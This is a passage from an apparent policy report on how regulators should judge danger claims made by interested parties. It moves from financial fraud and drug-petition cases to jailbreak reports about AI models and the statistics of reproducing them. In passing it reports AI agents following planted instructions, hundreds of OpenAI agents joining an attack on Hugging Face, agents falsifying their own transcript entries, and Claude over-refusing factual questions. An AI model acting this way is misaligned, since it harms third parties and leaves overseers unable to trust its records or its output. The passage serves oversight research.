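Short sellers accused Wirecard, a German payments company, of fraud for years. In February 2016 an anonymous group calling itself Zatarra Research published a report alleging fraud and money laundering. BaFin, the German financial regulator, investigated the people behind the report for market manipulation. In January 2019 the Financial Times, drawing on a whistleblower's documents, began publishing articles about forged contracts in Wirecard's Singapore office, and the shares fell sharply.

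BaFin responded on February 18, 2019, by banning new short positions in Wirecard for two months. It said market confidence was at risk, and it had never before imposed such a ban for a single company. In April it filed a criminal complaint against several short sellers and two of the newspaper's journalists. Many investors took the ban to mean that BaFin considered Wirecard a victim, and the shares recovered much of what they had lost.

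In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably didn't exist, and it filed for insolvency within days. That was more than four years after Zatarra's report and 17 months after the newspaper's first article of 2019. Prosecutors dropped their investigation of the journalists that September.

BaFin had some reason to be suspicious, because people do coordinate bad news with short positions, and Wirecard had told prosecutors that it was the target of such a scheme. But the money was missing whether or not the short sellers had coordinated. BaFin spent its effort on how the accusers were trading, although asking the banks in Asia to confirm Wirecard's balances could have tested the accusation directly.

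Fraser Perring, one of the people behind Zatarra, went on to co-found Viceroy, the firm that declared AMD worthless. A regulator that graded sources on their record would have struggled to grade him. He would have looked unreliable in 2018 because of AMD, but by 2020 he would have been one of the few people who seemed to have been right about Wirecard.

### What larger samples can show

These four cases are well remembered because they were dramatic, so we can't use them to estimate how often short sellers' claims are confirmed. Two academic studies cover many more companies, but each addresses a slightly different question from the one a regulator would ask.

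In *Short and Distort* (2020), Columbia law professor Joshua Mitts studied 1,720 pseudonymous articles attacking medium and large companies, published between 2010 and 2017 on the investor website Seeking Alpha. On average, the share price fell after an attack and then rebounded sharply, a pattern Mitts did not find when authors used their real names. He also found signs of unusual options trading around the attacks, and estimated the total mispricing at over $20 billion, or about $12 million per attack. He compared writing styles and found that some authors switched to a new pseudonym once readers had stopped trusting the old one.

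This is good evidence that accountability affects the quality of claims, but weaker evidence about whether any particular claim was false, since a price recovery shows only that investors changed their minds. Wirecard's shares also recovered in 2019, and the Zatarra report, though anonymous, was right that something was badly wrong at the company.

In *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (2010), Jonathan Karpoff and Xiaoxia Lou studied companies that US regulators had disciplined for misstating their accounts. They found that short positions in these companies rose unusually over the 19 months before the misconduct became public, and rose more when the misconduct was worse. Misconduct was also discovered faster when there was more short selling.

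Short sellers therefore seem to be good at noticing fraud. But the study starts with companies that had misbehaved, so it doesn't show how often short sellers are right. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 companies are fraudulent, and that short sellers target 40 of those and 160 of the honest ones. They have noticed 80% of the frauds, but only 20% of their targets are fraudulent. A regulator assessing claims of danger needs the second figure. Karpoff and Lou also measured trading, not published reports. Someone who quietly bets against a company has to be right to make money, while someone who publishes a report may only have to convince investors briefly.

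### The conviction of Andrew Left

On June 1, 2026, a Los Angeles jury convicted Andrew Left, one of the world's best-known short sellers, on 13 of 17 counts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Andrew Left Found Guilty of Securities Fraud* (2026). Left published as Citron Research and often appeared on business television. The Justice Department's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market* puts his profits from the scheme at $21 million or more between 2018 and 2023.

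The law firm Fenwick explains that the core of the fraud was Left's concealment of what he intended to do with his own shares, more than the accuracy of his reports. In the Justice Department's main example, which wasn't a short sale, Left bought options in November 2018 that would gain value if shares in the chipmaker Nvidia rose. He then announced on Twitter that Citron was buying and that the price, at the time about $144, would reach $165 before it fell to $120. Less than two hours later he sold everything he had bought before the tweet, at about $150, for a profit of at least $960,000.

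In another case, Left called a company a fraud on television and said he had closed only a small part of his position, when he had closed most of it earlier that day. Prosecutors also showed that he hid his financial ties to hedge funds. Even people who knew Left had a position would have been misled about how long he planned to keep it and who else was involved.

Left had a disclaimer saying that he may trade at any time. Edwin Dorsey, a former newsletter publisher who attended much of the trial, told Institutional Investor (*After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*) that prosecutors objected to the word "may". They thought someone who already knows he will sell should say so. The judge's instructions to the jury drew on the legal idea of a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out.

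Carson Block of Muddy Waters called that instruction grounds for an appeal. He argues that it comes from a case about what companies must tell investors in their own filings, and that Citron owed its Twitter followers no such duty. Block is a short seller too, so he has an interest in the answer, but the legal question is a real one. Left intends to appeal and told Semafor that the case matters for free speech. The judge had scheduled sentencing for August 31, with a maximum of 25 years in prison on the most serious count. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has also brought civil charges against Left, according to Investment Executive's *U.S. short seller convicted*.

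Other short sellers have changed their disclosures without waiting for the appeal. Muddy Waters used to tell readers that it intended to begin closing "a substantial majority" of its position when a report came out, and has since added the words "possibly all". Kerrisdale Capital gave a sarcastic but fairly good disclosure, telling readers to assume that it had shorted a lot of the stock just before publishing and would buy it all back just afterwards.

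Prosecutors seem to be applying the same reasoning elsewhere. Bloomberg Law's *Andrew Left Case Maps New Fraud Frontier* (2026) notes that a federal appeals court in October 2025 revived charges against traders accused of misleading their social media followers about their own trading.

### Disclosing an interest or banning the claim

Since 2012, European law has required anyone with a net short position of at least 0.5% of a listed company's shares to publish it under their own name, and to report smaller positions privately to the regulator. The United States has no comparable rule for naming individual short sellers, so it relies more on prosecuting those who mislead people.

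These cases support disclosure of a critic's financial interest over a ban on short selling. Everyone who read the St. Jude report knew that Muddy Waters was betting against the company. Critics were testing the report's evidence within days, and the flaws still got fixed. In Germany, the ban and the criminal complaint put pressure on the people making the claim, while Wirecard carried on for more than a year. The comparison is rough, since outsiders can buy a defibrillator and test it but can't easily check for fake bank balances. But BaFin could have watched for manipulation and checked the balances without banning short selling.

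Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't fully correct for it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people guessing discounted the advice, but not enough. An official who reads that a source has a financial interest may likewise discount the claim too little, feeling that disclosure has solved the problem.

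A box marked "I may have a financial interest" is nearly useless for judging danger claims, as the CTS and Left cases showed. A regulator should instead ask what the source holds, when it plans to sell and who else will share the profit. The last question would have covered both MedSec's share of Muddy Waters' profits and Left's dealings with hedge funds.

In the two security cases, which are most like a claim about a jailbreak, the source was right that flaws existed but badly wrong about the consequences. That fits the incentives, because outsiders can test a flaw, but nobody can test a prediction of bankruptcy on the day it appears. The pattern doesn't always hold, since Sparks was wrong about the defect itself and Wirecard's critics hardly exaggerated.

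### Where the comparison with AI fails

Investors with money at stake respond immediately to a short seller's report. St. Jude's shares closed only 5% lower, which suggested that investors didn't believe the company would lose half its revenue. An official who hears that a model is dangerous usually has no such signal. Anthropic's shares weren't publicly traded when Amazon made its claim about Fable 5. At a company as large as Google, a failed safeguard on one model would barely affect the share price.

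Even an accurate share price wouldn't show how dangerous a product is, because share prices measure damage to shareholders. Abbott had agreed to pay about $85 a share for St. Jude, so St. Jude's price in August 2016 mostly reflected whether investors thought the purchase would go ahead. A flaw that could kill a few patients without costing the company much would hardly have moved it. Share prices have the same limitation for AI models, since most of the people a dangerous model could hurt aren't shareholders.

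A rival's incentives also last longer than a short seller's. Left could close a position in two hours and had no reason to care what regulators did the next month. A company that sells a competing model gains customers every day the other model stays offline, so it has a reason to keep raising new concerns after officials have answered the first one.

The most practical difference is that an AI developer can change a model's safeguards for everyone overnight, before anyone tests the model. The Michigan researchers could buy the same model of defibrillator that Muddy Waters had used, and the pacemakers kept their flaws until patients came in for an update a year later. Officials should therefore ask the AI developer, on the day a claim arrives, to preserve the version named in it, including the safeguards.

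## What happened when competitors reported dangers

Regulators have both neglected sound warnings from competitors and spent time on weak ones. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave too little weight to a rival's warnings about the investment manager Bernard Madoff, whose fraud then continued for years. The FDA, the US drug regulator, has had more trouble with false alarms. Drug makers keep sending it concerns about cheaper competing drugs, and it has to answer them even though it rejects nearly all.

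### Harry Markopolos and Bernard Madoff

Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, using money from some investors to pay others who wanted to withdraw theirs. When he confessed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion that didn't exist.

In the late 1990s, Harry Markopolos's boss at Rampart, a Boston investment firm, asked him to try to match Madoff's steady returns, and he soon concluded that they were impossible (Zarroli, 2009, *Whistle-Blower Tried To Expose Madoff, He Testifies*). Markopolos found the problem because he was Madoff's competitor.

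He gave the SEC versions of his complaint in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. The last version listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely" (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). Kotz, the SEC's Inspector General, had spent eight months investigating why the agency missed the fraud.

According to Kotz's full report, from August 2009, the enforcement staff doubted the complaint almost immediately because Markopolos was neither an insider nor one of Madoff's investors. They also suspected his motives, because he was a competitor and seemed to be looking for a bounty.

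Simona Suh, the staff attorney on the case, gave a milder account in sworn testimony to the SEC Office of Inspector General (2009). She said that the bounty didn't affect her view of Markopolos and that she gave little thought to his motives. She was concerned that he had no personal knowledge of a fraud and was mostly arguing that the returns were too good to be true. Her branch chief, Meaghan Cheung, had written in an email that she had "some qualms" about him. The SEC's Boston office told Cheung that some of his earlier tips had led to very good cases and others to nothing. Suh thought this record made him more credible, but nobody contacted the people he had named in his complaint.

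The suspicion about the bounty was also mistaken. *Outsourcing Fraud Detection* (Hornblower, 2011) explains that until 2010 the SEC could pay only for tips about insider trading. Markopolos had described two possible frauds. One was front-running, or trading ahead of customers' orders. He thought reporting it might earn him a reward, but he doubted that it was happening. He believed the fraud was a Ponzi scheme, and he pointed out in the complaint that the SEC would pay him nothing for exposing one.

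In any case, the SEC didn't need to trust him. Madoff claimed to own billions of dollars in shares, and the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps central records of US shareholdings, could have told the SEC whether he did. In 1992 the SEC looked at DTC records but got them from Madoff. In a later examination, staff drafted a letter asking the brokerage industry's regulator for trading data but never sent it because they thought the reply would take too long to review. In another examination, a financial institution that supposedly handled Madoff's trades replied that his account had shown no activity in the period, and nobody followed up.

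In 2006 the enforcement staff asked Madoff for his DTC account number. He expected a call to DTC to end the scheme, according to Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC’s Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*. Cooley's *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled* notes that he "was astonished" when nobody followed up. Kotz's investigators later obtained the records. In January 2005 Madoff had told one client fund that he held about $2.5 billion in shares of large American companies for it, but his DTC account contained less than $18 million of such shares.

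In *Submission on Behalf of Meaghan Cheung*, Cheung's lawyers at Morvillo Abramowitz wrote that she had few staff, that SEC examiners had told her most of the allegations were already disproved, and that Madoff's largest client, Fairfield Greenwich, had vouched for him. These are real excuses for a busy official. But the earlier examination had concentrated on front-running, and Suh testified that she didn't believe it had focused on a Ponzi scheme. Fairfield Greenwich also had an interest in vouching for Madoff, since it earned fees on the money it placed with him. The staff discounted the critic's claims because of his interest but seem to have accepted Fairfield's assurance without a similar discount.

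Rivalry was only one cause of the failure. Suh had never worked on a Ponzi case. In *Written Testimony of Harry Markopolos*, Markopolos (2009) blamed incompetence and said he had seen no sign of corruption. The SEC also had warnings from people who weren't looking for a bounty. In 2003 a respected hedge fund manager questioned whether Madoff was really trading as many options as he claimed. The next year, examiners found similar doubts in the internal emails of another firm, which had its own money invested with Madoff.

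The SEC's inquiries ended up helping Madoff. When investors hesitated, he told them the agency had examined him, and Kotz found that this reassured some of them. An AI developer could use a closed inquiry in the same way, so a regulator that closes one should say exactly what it tested.

Varma argued in *The SEC Madoff Investigation Report* in 2009 that complaints from rivals are the best leads a regulator can get. Congress moved some way towards this view in 2010, when it let the SEC pay outsiders for "independent analysis" as well as inside knowledge. The reward is 10% to 30% of what the agency collects, in cases with penalties over $1 million. Under that law, Markopolos could have had a financial interest in the claim he actually believed. But unlike a drug company, which can profit from a complaint even if it fails, an SEC tipster earns a reward only if the case succeeds.

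### Drug makers' petitions against generic rivals

When a brand-name drug loses its legal protection, other companies can sell much cheaper copies, called generics. Anyone can file a "citizen petition" asking the FDA to address a concern about the safety or effectiveness of a drug, including a generic it hasn't yet approved. Most petitions come from makers of brand-name drugs, according to the USC Schaeffer Center.

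Feldman, Frondorf and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games*, calculated what delaying a competitor can be worth. Sovaldi, a hepatitis C drug, had US sales of $7.9 billion in 2014, or almost $2 billion a quarter. Even if competition had lowered the price by only 10%, a three-month delay would have been worth about $198 million to the manufacturer, far more than a petition costs.

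*Five Actions To Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* (Carrier, 2018) reports that the FDA denied 92% of petitions aimed at pending generics between 2011 and 2015. An earlier study, *Citizen Petitions* (Carrier and Wander, 2012), found that the agency denied 81% of petitions that competitors filed against drug companies between 2001 and 2010. The two studies counted somewhat different kinds of petition, so the higher figure may not reflect a real increase.

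Feldman and colleagues found 249 petitions from 2000 to 2012 that could have delayed a generic drug, about 14% of all petitions to the FDA on any subject, including food and tobacco. They could establish at least part of the timeline for 164 of them. The largest group was filed in the six months before the FDA approved the generic, though a company that cared mainly about safety would often have had years to raise its concerns. The timing may partly reflect the FDA holding back approvals until it had answered late petitions, but in that case the petitions would have caused the delay that their critics complain about.

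Neither the denial rate nor the timing proves that any particular petition was false. The FDA has denied some petitions without deciding whether the concern was right, because it wasn't ready to rule on the generic. Rejected petitioners can also be partly right. In 2005 Biovail, which made the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL, asked the FDA to require stricter tests of generic versions. The FDA refused most of what it asked for and approved the first copies in December 2006. Patients then complained that one of them, Budeprion XL 300 mg, didn't work as well, and in 2012 an FDA-sponsored study found that it didn't deliver the drug into the blood as the original did. The manufacturer withdrew it. Biovail had been right to doubt that the required tests were good enough, though it hadn't predicted that exact fault.

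### What section 505(q) requires

Congress tried to discourage abusive petitions in 2007 by adding section 505(q) to the main US drug law. The FDA can now delay approving a generic drug because of a petition only if it finds that the delay is necessary to protect public health. It must answer the petition within 150 days, down from 180 before 2012.

The petition's signer must certify, under penalty of perjury, that it includes all the information it relies on and representative information unfavourable to it. The signer must have taken reasonable steps to find the unfavourable information, and must state when the company first learned the facts and who is paying for the petition. An AI regulator could copy these rules almost word for word. A rival that had found a jailbreak would have to report its failed attempts and any comparison models that did just as well, and admit if it had waited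 for a competitor's launch to come forward.

The FDA can also deny a petition at any point if the petitioner's primary purpose was to delay approval and the petition does not, on its face, raise valid scientific or regulatory issues. In 2019 guidance, the agency listed signs of such a purpose, including a long unexplained wait before filing, a series of petitions that could have been one, and a filing just before a generic's expected approval.

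The second condition protects true claims made by people with bad motives, but makes the power hard to use, because a company with good scientists can nearly always write a petition that raises some valid question. Feldman and colleagues concluded that the 2007 reforms hadn't reduced the number of petitions that could cause delay. The FDA told Congress that it shared the concern, although its annual reports list only a few approvals that it formally delayed. The public numbers don't measure how much staff time the petitions took from other work.

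In the most extreme alleged case of abuse, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, sued the drug maker ViroPharma in 2017. GaBI Online's *Delaying generics using citizen petitions* reported that the FTC accused the company of filing repetitive and unsupported petitions to protect its antibiotic Vancocin. The courts dismissed the case without deciding whether the petitions were a sham, because the conduct had stopped years earlier and the law the FTC relied on covered only current or imminent violations.

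### Who has to supply the proof

Advertising regulators avoid having to judge a challenger's motive by making the advertiser prove its own claim. In the United States, companies can challenge a competitor's advertisement before the National Advertising Division, a body that the industry set up to police itself. The challenger has to pay a fee and identify the claim, but the advertiser must show that it had a reasonable basis for making it. In 2020 T-Mobile used this system against AT&T, which was advertising part of its 4G network as "5G Evolution". T-Mobile obviously wanted to take AT&T's customers, but AT&T still had to support the name with evidence. It couldn't, and after losing an appeal it agreed to stop using the name in its advertising.

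An AI regulator could apply the same rule when a developer has advertised a safeguard. If a company says its model won't help people make weapons and a rival produces a transcript of the model doing so, the company should hand over the tests behind its claim. The rule works less well when a rival says a model has some dangerous ability that nobody has advertised. No developer can prove that its model is harmless in every respect, and a rival that could demand such proof without providing anything itself could easily keep its competitor busy. So the rival should have to provide a specific test first.

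Competition authorities are more suspicious of rivals, because a rival's interests can be the reverse of the public's. If two companies merge and raise prices, customers lose but competitors gain, because they can raise their prices too. A competitor that complains about a merger may fear that the merged company will be cheaper or better. The US merger guidelines of 2010, which the agencies replaced in 2023, therefore told officials not to rely routinely on rivals' overall views of a merger, but said that rivals might still provide relevant facts.

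This is also a good rule for rivals' reports about AI models. If the SEC had followed it when Markopolos reported Madoff, it would have needed to check only whether Madoff owned the shares.

### Dario Amodei on DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that became famous in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that anyone can download and run. In early February, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said on the *ChinaTalk* podcast that DeepSeek's model had done worse than basically any other in Anthropic's tests of whether models provide information useful for making biological weapons. He said it had no blocks at all against providing such information. He added that he didn't think DeepSeek's current models were "literally dangerous" in this respect, but that later ones might be.

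The first statement was that DeepSeek had poor safeguards, and the second was that users still gained little from getting past them. Headlines concentrated on the first, so an official who read only the headlines would have missed that Amodei himself was playing down the immediate danger. His concession deserves more belief than the complaint because it weakened his case against a competitor.

Amodei had a policy interest as well as a commercial one. The week before, he had published an essay arguing that DeepSeek's progress made US controls on chip exports to China more important. Anthropic published neither its questions nor the model's answers, and Amodei didn't specify which DeepSeek model it had tested. There is a good reason to keep questions about biological weapons secret, but outsiders could only run different tests on the downloadable model and see whether they got similar results.

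### What security companies and the US government found

Security companies soon published such tests. Cisco, which sells products for protecting AI systems, worked with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. They used an automated jailbreaking method to test R1 on 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and R1 blocked none of them. Enkrypt AI, another security vendor, reported that R1 was 11 times as likely as OpenAI's o1 to produce harmful output.

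Both companies had a stake in their claims, but Cisco's result was easy to check because the requests and the model were public. The result was also less alarming when compared with other models' results. Llama 3.1, a downloadable model from the American company Meta, failed on 96% of the same requests, and OpenAI's GPT-4o failed on 86%. Cisco showed that R1's safeguards were very weak, but not that they were uniquely weak. It also did not measure whether the answers increased anyone's capabilities.

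CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, published its own evaluation of DeepSeek on September 30, 2025. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer. Agents built on DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material.

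These results supported what Amodei and the security companies had said about safeguards. They didn't confirm his claim about biological weapons, because CAISI's evaluation didn't measure how much the model would help someone make one. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the best American ones, especially in hacking and software engineering. Its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 mainly measured the model's abilities and placed it several months behind the leading American models.

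For a model that anyone can download, capabilities matter more than the jailbreak rate. Someone with the files can retrain the model to stop refusing, so even excellent safeguards may not last long. Officials therefore need to know what the model can do without safeguards and whether other downloadable models can already do the same.

### When the government has an interest

CAISI had better access to staff and computing power than most private testers, and nobody was paying it for a bad result. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry and runs export controls. The department announced the 2025 evaluation with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said American AI dominates and relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation also compared prices and reported that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese government narratives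 more often. Customers may care about both findings, but neither is evidence that a model can help someone commit an attack.

A government with a stake in the result is most likely to influence which models it tests, what it compares them with and how it announces the result. CAISI's 94% is probably about right, because CAISI described its methods, other testers can download the same models, and Cisco had found much the same result with a different test. The contrast with 8% deserves more caution. Judging by Cisco's figures, the gap would probably have been much smaller with a different choice of American models.

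A regulator outside the United States and China should treat an American evaluation of a Chinese model, or a Chinese evaluation of an American one, as it would a competent rival's report. It can use the measurements, then repeat the most important one with comparison models from several countries. This is fairly easy for downloadable models, but the regulator may have to ask the developer for help if a model is available only through the developer's servers.

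### Accusations of copying

American companies have also accused Chinese ones of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers so that it learns some of the same abilities. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, violating OpenAI's terms of service. DeepSeek later said, in material published with a paper in *Nature*, that it hadn't deliberately trained on OpenAI's output, though the web pages it used might have contained some.

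In February 2026, Anthropic made a more detailed accusation, that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed just over 150,000 of these, less than 1%, to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies through internet addresses, account details and information from partners, but it didn't publish the logs, so outsiders couldn't check the attribution. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek couldn't verify it either, because it measured what the models did, which can't establish where their training data came from.

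Anthropic argued that the copying was also a danger, because a copied model may acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. A regulator can test for those abilities without establishing whether the model was copied. If the Chinese model helps with an attack and comparable models don't, it is dangerous even if its developer copied nothing. If it doesn't help, the copying may still break a contract or the law, but that is a separate complaint.

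### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results on the same day in August. Each gave the other access with some of the usual external safeguards switched off. This was unusual, because AI companies' terms often restrict what competitors can do with their models. Weeks before the results came out, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude but said it would still allow safety testing.

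Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. It also reported that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Claude Opus 4 in most of its tests. OpenAI found that Claude models were good at following the right instructions when a user's conflicted with the developer's. The Claude models did worse than o3 in some jailbreak tests, and in a test of factual accuracy they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, though they made fewer things up.

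Both companies published results that favoured the other, which makes their criticisms easier to believe. Each could also rerun the tests on its own model and object if a result was wrong. That is a stronger check than Amodei's remarks on DeepSeek had faced, or than outsiders could make of Amazon's unpublished report on Fable 5. Outsiders could try similar prompts on the public versions of the models, but not with the same safeguards switched off. No government seems to have repeated the exchange and published the results.

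Anthropic warned that it knew its own models better than OpenAI's and that its comparisons might not be entirely fair. The two companies had also chosen the tests themselves and shared an interest in not alarming the public about AI in general. A regulator using such exchanges could choose some of the tests and have both companies send it the complete results before they agree on what to publish.

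## Testing whether the claim is true

OpenAI and Anthropic could each check the other's criticisms in 2025 because they had their own models and records. A regulator that receives a danger claim usually starts without the model or the records. It needs both for a reproduction, in which an independent party repeats the reported test to see whether it gets the same result. A successful reproduction shows that the model behaves as reported. To find out whether that behaviour is dangerous, the regulator also needs experts to judge the model's answers and other models' answers for comparison.

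### Fixing the version and settings

A name such as Fable 5 refers to a system that includes the main model, its hidden instructions, its classifiers and the older model that answers blocked requests. The developer can change any of these and keep the name. Understanding AI found that Fable 5 stopped blocking the question "What is protein?" soon after the launch. By August, Fable 5 was passing sensitive biology requests to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*.

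Testers therefore need access to the copy the developer preserved when the claim arrived. That copy must include the classifiers' settings, since Anthropic can widen or narrow their safety margin. Testers should also record the time of each run and the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary between attempts.

Testers may need to run the model both with and without its safeguards. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that a score without the safety classifiers applies to a model the public can't use, while a score with them can go out of date whenever Anthropic retunes them. To test a claim that the model has a dangerous ability, testers need the version without safeguards, because a refusal would hide the ability. To test a claim that the safeguards fail, they need the version the public had.

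### What the developer's logs add

A regulator can use the logs to confirm the reported exchange and to check whether anyone else has used the same technique, which it can't learn by repeating the test. After Pliny's posts about Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it had reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. A regulator could ask for a similar search, but should choose the search terms itself and read a sample of the results.

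In August 2026, after reading about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI, the evaluation organisation METR found that about 700 of the company's agents had joined a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). People had previously believed that only one or two agents took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

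How a developer selects records can also change the findings. METR first worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. OpenAI later gave it nearly 1,200 from a broader search, and METR substantially revised its report. Officials should ask how the developer chose the records and what it left out. If the claim concerns agents, they should also compare the transcripts with records that the agents couldn't alter. In over 7% of METR's transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified some entries, although the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments.

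### Repeating the test and then varying it

Testers should first repeat the reported test with the same prompts, settings and tools. If the test used a jailbreak, they should also make the same request without it. If the model answers just as often, there was no working safeguard for the jailbreak to bypass.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, made this comparison on eight downloadable models. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that 11.08% of answers to plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% under jailbreaks. For violent crimes the rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, but for sexual content it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. Someone who measured only the jailbroken requests would have thought jailbreaks had about the same effect in both categories.

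If the technique works, testers should change one thing at a time, such as the wording, the task or the account. Many jailbreaks have adjustable parts, and Maple and colleagues warn that a reported success rate may reflect only one version. Trying other tasks shows whether the jailbreak is narrow or unlocks a whole class of behaviour, and whether it works on more serious requests than those in the report, as officials feared in the case of Amazon's finding.

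Testers should choose which variations to try before they start, and report all of them. If they try 100 variations and one works once, they haven't confirmed the original claim, though they may have discovered something new.

### When the result doesn't reappear

A few failed attempts are weak evidence that a technique doesn't work. If a technique works 20% of the time, someone who tries it five times has about a one-in-three chance of seeing it fail every time. Twenty attempts would all fail only about 1% of the time, so twenty straight failures are good evidence against a 20% success rate. But if the technique works 5% of the time, there is more than a one-in-three chance that all twenty attempts will fail.

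Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no successes in *n* attempts can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3/*n*. Zero successes in 60 attempts therefore still allows a rate near 5%, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 attempts without a success. Running that many may be worthwhile when the possible harm is grave, because an attacker can automate thousands of attempts. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. At a very low temperature, a model may give nearly the same answer each time, and the tester then learns little more from 60 attempts than from one.

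The developer may also have fixed the problem. Anthropic says Fable 5's new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. At that rate, someone who tried the technique 20 times in July would have had at least an 80% chance of being blocked every time, even though Amazon's report had been accurate.

Suppose a technique reportedly works 20% of the time, and an official thinks the report is as likely to be true as invented. If twenty attempts on a preserved copy of the system all failed, the probability that the report was true would fall from 50% to about 1%. But if nobody preserved a copy, and there is an even chance that the developer has since blocked the technique completely, twenty failures would lower the probability only to about 34%.

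The reporter and the tester may also mean different things by success. Maple and colleagues found that some researchers count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, while others require an answer that achieves the harmful purpose. A jailbreak can have a high success rate by the first definition and a very low one by the second. They add that newer models may resist techniques that worked on older ones, and that a technique designed for one model may not work on another. The tester should therefore ask what the reporter counted as a success, and which model the reporter used, before concluding that the result was false.

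Researchers in this field have disagreed before about what counts as success. Alexandra Souly and colleagues tried to repeat a published jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-4 and couldn't reproduce the reported success. The model often responded, but its answers were too vague to be much use. Their 2024 paper, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced a new scoring method that gives a refusal zero and gives other answers more points for being specific and convincing.

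### How automated scoring goes wrong

Testers who make hundreds of attempts usually have another AI system read the answers and decide which attempts succeeded. These automated evaluators are cheap, but they make enough mistakes to change the result. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human judgements on two sets of answers. On the easier set, which included refusals, JADES did best, agreeing with the human labels 92.3% of the time. StrongREJECT reached 89.5% and HarmBench 88.3%, while JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar did noticeably worse.

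The harder set contained 330 answers, none of them refusals, and people had judged 73 to be successful jailbreaks. JailbreakBench matched their judgments 85.5% of the time, but an evaluator that called every attempt a failure would have scored 78%. Only 64.7% of the successes JailbreakBench reported were real, a measure called precision. Its F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of real successes it found), was 69.6%.

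These figures imply that JailbreakBench found 55 of the 73 real successes, a recall of about 75%. It also wrongly counted 30 of the 257 failures as successes, a false-positive rate of about 12%. A tester who knows these two rates can correct the success rate that an evaluator reports:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

If this evaluator reports a 20% success rate, the true rate is (20 − 12) ÷ (75 − 12), or about 13%. In 1,000 attempts, about 127 would really have succeeded, and the evaluator would have found 95 of them. It would also have reported 105 of the 873 failures as successes, so more than half of its 200 reported successes would be false. If it reports a rate of 12%, the true rate could be close to zero.

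The correction is uncertain because JailbreakBench's false-positive rate was measured on only 257 failures. That rate could plausibly be from 8% to 16%, which would put the corrected rate from about 18% down to 7%.

A better evaluator reduces the problem. JADES had a false-positive rate of 3.9% on the harder set and would have reported about 15% for the same answers. Mu noted that the two best evaluators, JADES and StrongREJECT, both break the judgement into smaller questions instead of asking for a single verdict. In Mu's test, all the evaluators that needed a general-purpose language model used the same one, so they might do better or worse with a different model.

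The formula can fail completely if the error rates were measured on a different kind of answer. The evaluator that MLCommons used missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones as unsafe. MLCommons had tuned it to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, which tends to produce more false alarms. At those rates, it should have flagged at least 37.9% of the answers even if all of them were safe. But in the benchmark it flagged only 18.65% of the answers to jailbroken requests, so the formula gives a true rate of unsafe answers below zero.

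The evaluator must have raised far fewer false alarms in the benchmark than on the 859 answers MLCommons used to measure its errors. One possible reason is that the benchmark had more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Mu's 12% has a similar limitation because it comes from answers that weren't refusals. Applying it to a test full of refusals would remove too many successes.

A regulator can have people check some of the results from its own test, so that it doesn't have to rely on someone else's error rates. Suppose an evaluator reports 80 successes in 400 attempts. Experts read all 80 and confirm 50. They also read a random 40 of the other 320 and find one success that the evaluator missed, which suggests about eight among the 320. The estimate is 58 successes out of 400, or 14.5%. In a test with only 60 attempts, people can read every answer.

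### Having experts judge the answers

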